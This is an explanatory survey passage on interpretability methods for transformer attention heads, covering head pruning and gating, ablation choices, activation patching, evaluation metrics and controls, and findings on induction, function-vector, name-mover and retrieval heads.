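With a penalty, a researcher can control the number of surviving heads only indirectly, by changing the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found the number hard to control when they applied Voita and colleagues' method to BERT. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11, but some other increases in $\lambda$ left more heads. No setting kept more than 117 of the 144 heads.

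Their own method, differentiable subset pruning, takes the number of heads to keep, $K$, as an input. Each head has a learned score. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and picks out the $K$ highest, using softmaxes so that gradients can pass through the choice. The first softmax gives most of its weight to the head with the highest noisy score. The method then lowers each head's score according to the weight it has just received and applies another softmax, which mostly picks the next head. After $K$ rounds, each head's gate is the sum of the weights it received. The following example keeps two heads out of three:

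| Head | Noisy score | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each round distributes a total weight of 1, so the gates add up to $K$. A setting called the temperature, 0.25 in the example, controls how sharply each softmax favours the highest score. Li and colleagues start with a high temperature, which spreads the weight over many heads, and lower it during training until the gates are close to 0 or 1. In one run that kept 12 of BERT's heads, the chosen set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the remaining training adapted the model's weights to it. When they left the temperature fixed, the method never converged on a set.

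Li and colleagues used the method in two ways. In the pipelined version, they finished training the model, froze its weights and then trained only the scores. In the joint version, they trained the scores and the weights together. Comparing the two shows how much retraining matters.

On MultiNLI, the frozen BERT kept an accuracy above 70% with 24 of its 144 heads when learned gates selected them. Accuracy was below 50% with the same number of heads selected by the gradient score, even though Li and colleagues recalculated that score as they removed heads. A German-English translation model with 72 heads kept more than 20 BLEU with 24 heads selected by learned scores, but produced nothing meaningful when the gradient score was used. Learning the gates together therefore selects much better sets of heads than the gradient ranking, without changing the weights.

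The joint version did even better. With 12 heads, half as many as the frozen model had, BERT lost only 5.5 percentage points of accuracy and got about 80% right. The translation model lost 4.22 BLEU with four heads. Much of the success of very small sets of heads therefore comes from retraining the model to work with them. Anyone who wants to know which heads an existing model relies on has to keep its weights fixed.

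### Gates on a frozen language model

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, trained gates to select heads in four versions of Llama 3, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They froze the model's weights and learned one gate per head, which took minutes. Each gate was a number between 0 and 1, with no random sampling. To fit the gates, they needed only prompts with correct answers, which could include several steps of reasoning.

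Freezing the weights leaves a problem of interpretation. If a gate ends up near 1, the head may be necessary, or the task may simply have given the gate no reason to move. Nam and colleagues therefore fitted the gates twice, with a small pressure in opposite directions. They minimised

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the loss on the correct answers $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, which rises with the gate value $G_h$. It is clipped to keep the second term weaker than the task loss. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and produces the set $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them closed and produces $G^-$. Both fits start from the same gates, which were fitted earlier without the second term.

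| Class | Gate under pressure to open, $G^+$ | Gate under pressure to close, $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A facilitating head helps with the task, so its gate stays open even under pressure to close. An interfering head hurts performance on the task, so its gate stays closed even under pressure to open. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes depending on the pressure. For example, a head with $G^+=0.95$ and $G^-=0.10$ scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.86 for irrelevance.

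As a check, Nam and colleagues started from the $G^+$ gates, turned individual heads fully on and then fully off, and compared the model's predictions. Switching off the top facilitating heads made the correct answer less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. But the other gates stayed at their fitted values, so a head might behave differently in the ordinary model, where every head is fully on.

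Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with an older intervention, which copies a head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heads that stood out in those experiments had higher facilitation scores than the rest. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in the next.

The gates show whether a head helps, but not what it does. To narrow down what heads do, Nam and colleagues fitted a single set of gates to keep one ability while removing another. They used six simple word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, in two formats. One gave the model ten examples, and the other gave a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

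With plurals as the sixth task, gates fitted to keep the ten-example format and lose the instruction format cut accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates fitted to do the reverse cut accuracy to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. Across all six tasks, accuracy in the format being kept held up in four tasks for examples and three for instructions. This suggests that the model uses partly different heads to work out a task from examples and to follow an instruction. The drops to 0% are less informative, because the fitting rewarded wrong answers in the unwanted format, and gates can cause wrong answers by disrupting the model as well as by removing the ability.

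### Different fits, different heads

Nam and colleagues applied the main method to grammar questions, commonsense questions and mathematics problems with worked solutions. For grammar, 25.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and 63.0% had an irrelevance score that high. The shares for commonsense were similar, at 27.4% and 64.6%. Mathematics needed more heads, with 52.6% facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant, probably because writing out a solution takes language and notation as well as calculation.

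These percentages don't show that the heads identified as facilitating varied widely between fits. Nam and colleagues repeated every fit with ten random seeds on the same model and task. They counted the heads that scored at least 0.5 for facilitation in all ten fits, and those that did so in at least one.

| Model | Grammar: all / any (%) | Commonsense: all / any (%) | Mathematics: all / any (%) |
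|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.2 / 72.1 | 3.9 / 56.6 | 38.3 / 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.5 / 67.9 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 24.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.3 / 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.4 / 68.5 | 18.7 / 60.3 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads. For grammar, about 14 of them were facilitating in all ten fits, and about 700 in at least one. These figures are closer to what random choice would produce than to what a fixed choice would. If every fit had chosen the same quarter of the heads, both figures would be about 256. If each fit had chosen a quarter at random, almost no head would have appeared in all ten fits, and about 970 would have appeared in at least one.

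Some heads were facilitating in one fit and interfering in another. In the same model, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for grammar in at least one fit, and 59.2% were interfering in at least one. These shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads must have been both. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's effect depends on which other heads are active, and that a model contains several sets of heads that are each enough for the task.

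### Necessary heads and sufficient sets

A set of heads is sufficient for a task if the model can do the task with only those heads on. A head is necessary if the model fails without it, even with all the others on. Suppose a model has three heads, where A and B supply the same information and C uses it:

| Heads left on | Does the model succeed? |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Yes |
| A and C | Yes |
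| B and C | Yes |
| A and B | No |
| C | No |

The two smallest sufficient sets are A with C and B with C, so only C is necessary. A gating method that returns A and C has found a sufficient set, but that doesn't make A necessary. Repeated fits would always keep C, along with A in some fits and B in others.

If this happens in Llama 3, there is no unique essential set of heads for grammar. The 14 or so heads that appear in every fit may be necessary, like C, and most of the others are replaceable. A single fit isn't enough to distinguish the necessary heads from the replaceable ones. Even some of the 14 may be unnecessary, because there may be a set without them that none of the ten fits found.

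The gap also depends on the method. Adding more fits can only lower the share of heads that appear in all of them and raise the share that appear in at least one. Some of the variation may come from fits that settled on poor gate values, and the cutoff of 0.5 makes small differences in a gate look like a change of class. But these problems affect mathematics too, where far more heads appeared in every fit, so they probably don't explain most of the gap for grammar.

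### Searching for a set with built-in redundancy

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, tried to include this redundancy in the definition of the set. They look for the smallest set of heads such that the model does badly when the whole set is off, but switching any $K$ heads in the set back on restores performance to a chosen threshold. The whole set is therefore necessary, but if it has more than $K$ heads, no single head is. Any $K$ of them are sufficient, though only with the rest of the model still running.

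The requirement that the model do badly without the set is essential. Chowdhary and colleagues list it separately, as a property of the set, and the paper's formal definition includes only the condition about switching $K$ heads back on. Any $K$ heads in the model would meet that condition, because switching them all back on gives the full model.

An exact search would again involve about $2^n$ subsets, so they first mask five neighbouring layers at a time and keep the most sensitive quarter of the layers as candidates. They then switch off all the heads in those layers and switch random groups back on, starting with groups half the size of the candidate set. They test ten such groups and take the one that restores the least performance. If that group falls below the threshold, they drop its heads from the candidates. Otherwise, they halve the group size and continue until the groups contain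 $K$ heads.

They applied this to Gemma-9B, with $K$ set to 10, on three tasks that required telling correct sentences, equations and short word problems from incorrect ones. They trained a simple classifier on at most five dimensions of the model's final vector and measured how well it separated the correct examples from the incorrect ones, rather than scoring the model's own answers. This test shows whether the final vector contains the information, but not whether the model uses it.

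The threshold was also low, since ten heads had to restore only a quarter of the lost performance. For equations, guessing gets 50%, and the classifier scored 55% without the sensitive layers and 99% with the full model. Ten heads counted as sufficient if they raised its score to 66%.

The search selected mostly early-layer heads for grammar, heads throughout the model for equations, and early-layer heads plus a group in higher layers for word problems. The heads it selected most often for one task were rarely those it selected most often for another. Grammar and equations shared about 20% of their heads when the comparison included weaker ones.

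Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each task, and the selected heads varied from run to run. They suggest that several equivalent sets may exist for each task, which agrees with the results for Llama 3. Some of the variation could also come from the search itself, because ten random groups at each step are a tiny sample of the possible ones.

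## What should replace the output of a masked head?

A head mask of 0 replaces a head's output with zeros, which the head may never produce normally. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 4.8 when the right answer is "A" and 5.2 when it is "B", and the two answers are equally common. Replacing the output with its average, 5.0, changes it by only 0.2. Replacing it with zero changes it by about 5, so zeroing mostly tests the effect of removing a constant that is the same for both answers.

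Later layers may depend on that constant. Suppose they subtract 5 from the head's output and multiply the result by 10 to get the logit difference between "B" and "A". The intact model then gives the right answer a probability of 88% on both kinds of input.

| Replacement | Logit difference, "B" minus "A" | Average loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 on A inputs, +2 on B inputs | 0.13 | 100 |
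| Average output, 5.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50 |
| Output on a random other input | −2 or +2 at random | 1.13 | 50 |
| Zero | −50 | 25.0 | 50 |

All three replacements remove the information about which kind of input the model received. With the average, the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers. With another input's value, it is wrong half the time, with the same confidence as when it is right. With zero, it always answers "A" with a probability close to 1.

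### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero ablation shows the effect of removing a head completely, which is what someone pruning the model needs to know. Mean ablation keeps the head's average output over a dataset and removes only the variation between inputs. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, so the replacement is always a vector that the head produces.

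A resampled value taken from a single other prompt can be unrepresentative. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled the outputs of whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters. The results varied so much with the choice of prompt that they averaged them over 15 prompts.

Mean ablation can also fail to distinguish between groups of heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads linked to reasoning with heads linked to the base model before reasoning training. In preliminary tests, mean ablation of either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore used zero ablation, and it treats a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. This caution is sensible because zero ablation also removes the heads' average output, which could account for some of the extra difference between the groups.

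### A constant fitted to do the least harm

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. It can delete information about the current input, and it can also "spoof" by adding misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero, mean and resampled values all delete the same information, since none depends on the current input, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing.

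To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$. By definition, no constant does less harm on average than $a^*$. A resampled value can't either, because its expected harm is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as $a^*$.

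There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate examples has not improved for 150 steps.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated each head and feed-forward block separately. As a reference, they also replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant names but keeps nearly everything else.

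| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's, median (%) | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing by this definition. But a head with a low score under optimal ablation may still be unsafe to remove. If a head outputs 5 on every input and later layers depend on that 5, optimal ablation gives the head an importance of zero, yet pruning it could ruin the model.

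### The replacement helps define the task

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the same problem in a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information unchanged, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it.

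Other researchers had tested three search algorithms on this model. The algorithms used or approximated resampling, but the researchers checked the results against the connections needed under zero ablation, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues checked the results against the connections needed under resampling, all three algorithms found exactly the right ones.

In the sentences about Mary and John, a head's average output over similar sentences still contains the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest mean ablation for studying how the model picks the right name, and zero ablation if the study also covers how the model comes to output a name at all.

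They also retested a published circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The original researchers kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, which preserved 87% of the logit difference. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads gave a median well over 100%, and some other combinations of choices gave less than 0%. A figure like 87% therefore means little unless researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the model.

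### Changing only the attention pattern

An experimenter can also leave a head's values alone and change its attention weights. This suits claims about where a head reads. In the toy model that continues "the cat sat", head A has values of 5, 1 and 6 for the three tokens. Different edits to its pattern have very different effects:

| Edit | Weights on "the", "cat", "sat" | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
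| None | 0.80, 0.04, 0.16 | 5 |
| Make attention uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4 |
| Cut the link to "the" before the softmax | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 5 |
| Cut the link to "the" after the softmax | 0, 0.04, 0.16 | 1 |

Cutting the link before the softmax works like a causal mask, so the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1. In this example, the head's output doesn't change, even though the token that had 80% of the weight is gone. Cutting the link after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, and here the head loses most of its output. The two methods measure different things, so "we blocked attention to this token" is incomplete without saying whether the link was cut before or after the softmax.

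### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a chosen prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves a head's output, and inserts it into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the head carries information that depends on the landmark. A head that only detects English text outputs much the same vector in both runs, so patching it changes little. The researcher could find that head by patching from an Italian version of the prompt.

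Researchers call the prompt with the right information "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Noising inserts a corrupted output into a clean run, to see whether the right answer disappears. Denoising inserts a clean output into a corrupted run, to see whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the answer from the outputs of heads A and B:

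| How C works | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Breaks the answer | Has no effect |
| C needs only one of them | Has no effect | Restores the answer |

Denoising can also hide earlier steps. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising either component breaks the prediction. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's saved output already reflects what the head supplied. But denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted.

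How the prompt is corrupted also affects which heads are found. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) either swapped one name for another or added random noise to the name's embedding. The two methods picked out different heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The heads that copy the right name normally give it an attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they behaved the same way with the names' roles reversed, but after noise, they gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Noise therefore seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible.

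Swaps can still miss important heads, depending on which names are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, both methods missed most of the three main copying heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

### Direct and total effects

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, which includes the changes it causes in later components. The direct effect includes only what the head itself adds to the final residual stream. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures it by replacing the head's corrupted output with its clean one just before the final normalisation, so the replacement can't change what later components add. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

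If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head that reads its output adds another 2, the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 5. If the later head instead adds 2 only when the first head is missing, the direct effect is still 3, but the total effect is 1. McGrath and colleagues found that total effects were smaller than direct ones in most layers and for most prompts, and that the two were only weakly correlated. They had expected total effects to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

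Studies of current models often report only one of these effects. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by their direct contribution to answers about medical terms. They note that this score leaves out any influence a head has through later layers, so a head with a low score could still be important.

Path patching tests a single connection. The experimenter changes head A's output for only one later component, and everything else receives the original. Ordinary patching cannot show whether head A affects the answer only through head B or affects it directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Path patching can distinguish these cases because patching the direct path from A to the output changes the answer only if A has a direct effect.

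### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose a model assigns a logit of 5 to "Mary", the correct answer, 3 to "John" and 0 to "dog". One head adds 3 to the logits of both names. Another adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "John". The table shows what happens when each head's contribution is removed. Its last column gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far all the output probabilities have moved from their original values.

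| Head removed | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" (%) | Top answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 88 | Mary | 0 |
| The head that raises both names | 2 | 79 | Mary | 0.09 |
| The head that separates the names | 0.5 | 62 | Mary | 0.17 |

Masking either head leaves accuracy unchanged because the top answer stays the same, while probability and KL divergence change for both. Only the logit difference isolates the head that helps choose between the names, so Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, generally prefer it.

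The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting point. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability of the right one, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 1.6. When the right answer's probability is already near zero, measuring probability can miss harmful heads completely. For example, head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by 0.03 at most. It fell by 0.022, less than the drop of about 0.027 needed for detection, but they did detect the head when they measured the logit difference.

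The logit difference can rise even when a patch only damages the model. A model run on corrupted input usually favours the wrong answer, so damage that evens out its predictions raises the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits of the two answers separately.

The score also depends on whether averaging over prompts comes before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 2 and 1. The ablated model keeps 73% of the average difference, but the percentages for the two prompts, 50% and 1,000%, average 525%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real circuit, where some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

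The choice of measure doesn't always change which heads a search finds. *Weight Patching* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for components that help it follow an instruction to answer in English capital letters. KL divergence and a measure based on the model's internal vectors highlighted nearly the same heads, though the paper reports this comparison for only one task.

### Controls

The first thing to check is whether the code masks the head's own output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a program that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output projection, where each number already mixes contributions from all the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of correct ablations, and the two lists of the top five heads did not overlap.

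A sound study also compares the chosen heads with random ones, matched in number and layer, because removing a head does more damage in some layers than in others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) drew its control heads from the same layers for this reason. With 512 heads to ablate, some late layers had too few other heads left to form a separate control set. If 60% of a layer's heads are on the list, only 40% remain, so a control set of equal size must include some of the chosen heads.

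Researchers should also choose heads on one set of inputs and test them on another. Huang did this on a copying task, where the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. On new examples, zeroing the five chosen heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop for randomly chosen heads from the same layers was 0.051.

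*ObserverBench* (2026) used attention only to shortlist 32 of a model's 784 query heads. It then selected eight of these by mean ablation and tested them on 256 new prompts. Each chosen head was matched with a control head from the same layer that shared its keys and values. The chosen heads had a much larger effect than the controls, and zero ablation gave the same ordering.

The last control tests whether masking leaves unrelated abilities intact. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that zeroing as few as five heads in Llama and Qwen models lowered scores on the target ability by up to 60% but largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks. The heads chosen on one set of mathematics problems also mattered on a separate arithmetic test.

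*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) combined this check with a matched control. Zeroing four chosen heads in a model's first layer cut accuracy on the target task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer left it at 84.7%. Language-modelling loss rose by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.12 and 0.10, so broader damage to the model doesn't explain the difference on the target task.

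Huang's five heads did less well on this check. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems about two thirds as much as it did on the copying task. GPT-2 small got none of these addition problems right even when intact, so accuracy could not have shown the damage. About 8% of random sets of heads were at least as selective for copying over addition as the chosen five, and in a larger repeat the share rose to 27%. The heads clearly affect copying, but the evidence that they are specialised for it is weak.

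## Which jobs have interventions found for heads in generative models?

Ablation can show that a model needs a head without showing what the head does. To establish a head's job, researchers have to specify what a head with that job should read and write, find the heads that fit, and check that ablating them harms the corresponding ability more than other abilities. In generative models, the evidence is strongest for jobs that involve some form of copying.

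### Induction heads

Text often repeats itself, and an induction head uses this to predict the next token. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered such heads in two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in 34 models of different sizes.

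One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times. The models split it into "D", "urs" and "leys". When the model reaches "urs" for the second time, two heads in different layers together produce "leys":

1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attended to "urs" and added information about it to the residual stream. The position of "leys" now records which token came before it.
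2. At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys contain information about the token before each position, so the query matches the key at "leys".
3. The head gives most of its weight to "leys", and its value-output part raises the logit of the token it reads.

A one-layer model can't do this, because no earlier layer has written the previous token into the position of "leys". GPT-2 seems to have a second way to get the same result. An earlier head attends to the previous "urs" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

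The rule also causes errors. In the same passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does, and models are worse at predicting "Potter" after they form induction heads than before.

To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used sequences of random tokens, repeated. In an invented sequence such as "cup nine blue fern cup nine blue", the head should attend from the second "blue" to "fern", which they call prefix matching, and raise the logit of "fern", which they call copying. Ordinary knowledge of English can't explain this behavior, because no grammar or common phrase links "blue" to "fern".

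Some heads that pass this test also match text that is related but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head attended to the matching word in another language while the model translated. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

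### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in a model's loss over the course of a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period in every model with more than one layer.

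Olsson and colleagues supported this with ablations in small models. In models with up to six layers and no feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Ablating these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward blocks, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause. Feed-forward blocks can interact with heads, and ablating heads one at a time can hide the importance of two heads that do similar work.

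They also intervened on the architecture. In some models, they let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the share $s$, between 0 and 1, for each head. This change gives an induction head the information it needs without a previous-token head. With it, in-context learning developed in one-layer models, where it otherwise barely appeared, and developed earlier in deeper ones. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, though other mechanisms could contribute in larger models.

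Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models, so their evidence for those models is timing, examples and the resemblance to small models. Something else could have caused both changes. For example, the jump may come when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful combinations. They also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models, so two changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

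More recent ablations extend the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The models needed induction heads for these artificial sequences, but the results are only weak evidence of how much ordinary prediction depends on those heads.

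### Function-vector heads

The term "in-context learning" often refers more narrowly to picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". It can't get this answer by literal copying, because "small" doesn't appear in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) searched for heads that carry information about the task a prompt's examples demonstrate. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent task. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for a task, such as giving opposites. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head carried information about the task. They added the average outputs of the heads with the strongest effects into a single "function vector". Adding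 this vector to the residual stream made a model more likely to carry out the task on a new word, even with no examples in the prompt.

This test is demanding because it checks whether the heads' output can start the behaviour, whereas masking only checks whether losing that output stops it. Even if adding a vector triggers a task, that doesn't prove the model normally relies on these heads alone.

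Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They found that learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, so they speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Their result is compatible with that of Olsson and colleagues, because the two groups measured different abilities. An induction head can considerably increase the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token by copying repeated names and phrases, but copying doesn't help on a test of opposites. Still, the comparison is evidence against treating induction heads as the general explanation for how large models learn from a prompt.

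### Copying the right name

The most detailed account of heads working together comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It found that 26 of the model's 144 heads take part and sorted them into seven classes. *HydraHead* still calls this the canonical worked example of finding a circuit made of heads.

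The model could solve the task by finding the names in the text, ruling out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The heads roughly follow this procedure:

| Heads | Reading from → to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" → first "John" | Signal that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | "went" → first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
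| Induction heads | Second "John" → "went" | Also signal that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | Final "to" → second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" → "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" → "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" → "Mary" | Copy "Mary" mainly when the usual name movers are off |

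The induction heads attend in their usual way here. On their own, they would suggest "went" as the word after the second "John", because it followed the first. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign that the name is a repeat.

The S-inhibition heads write information at the final "to" that changes the queries of the name movers in later layers. They do not need to supply the answer themselves. Without this information, a name mover could just as well attend to "John" and copy that, so the model needs heads that work out which name to avoid as well as heads that copy the other one.

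Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", then for earlier heads that influenced those, and so on. The replacement values came from sentences that used three different names instead of repeating one. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", as the account predicts.

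The description of individual steps seems solid. The share of GPT-2 small's behaviour that the circuit explains is less certain, because it depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, as Miller and colleagues later showed. The task is also very narrow, and the sentences follow a few fixed templates.

### Retrieval heads

To answer a question about a long report, a model has to find the relevant passage and bring its content into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found heads that do this by copying. They located these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to repeat a short statement (the needle) placed somewhere in a long, unrelated text (the haystack). One needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores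 Park.

A head gets credit for a needle token if the model is generating that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. When the model writes "sandwich", for example, the head has to be attending mostly to "sandwich" in the needle. With $g_h$ for the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ for the tokens of the needle, the score is

$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

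A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same score and tries to improve long-context models by optimising their retrieval heads.

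Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, since both attend to the token the model is about to produce. But an induction head locates that token by matching recent tokens to earlier ones, while a retrieval head has to locate the answer to a question.

Wu and colleagues then masked the heads with the highest scores and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, or about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50. Masking random heads did much less damage. With fewer of the high-scoring heads masked, the models left out part of the needle, such as the park. With more masked, they made up fluent but wrong answers, such as going to the beach. When unmasked models made something up, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a common attention sink.

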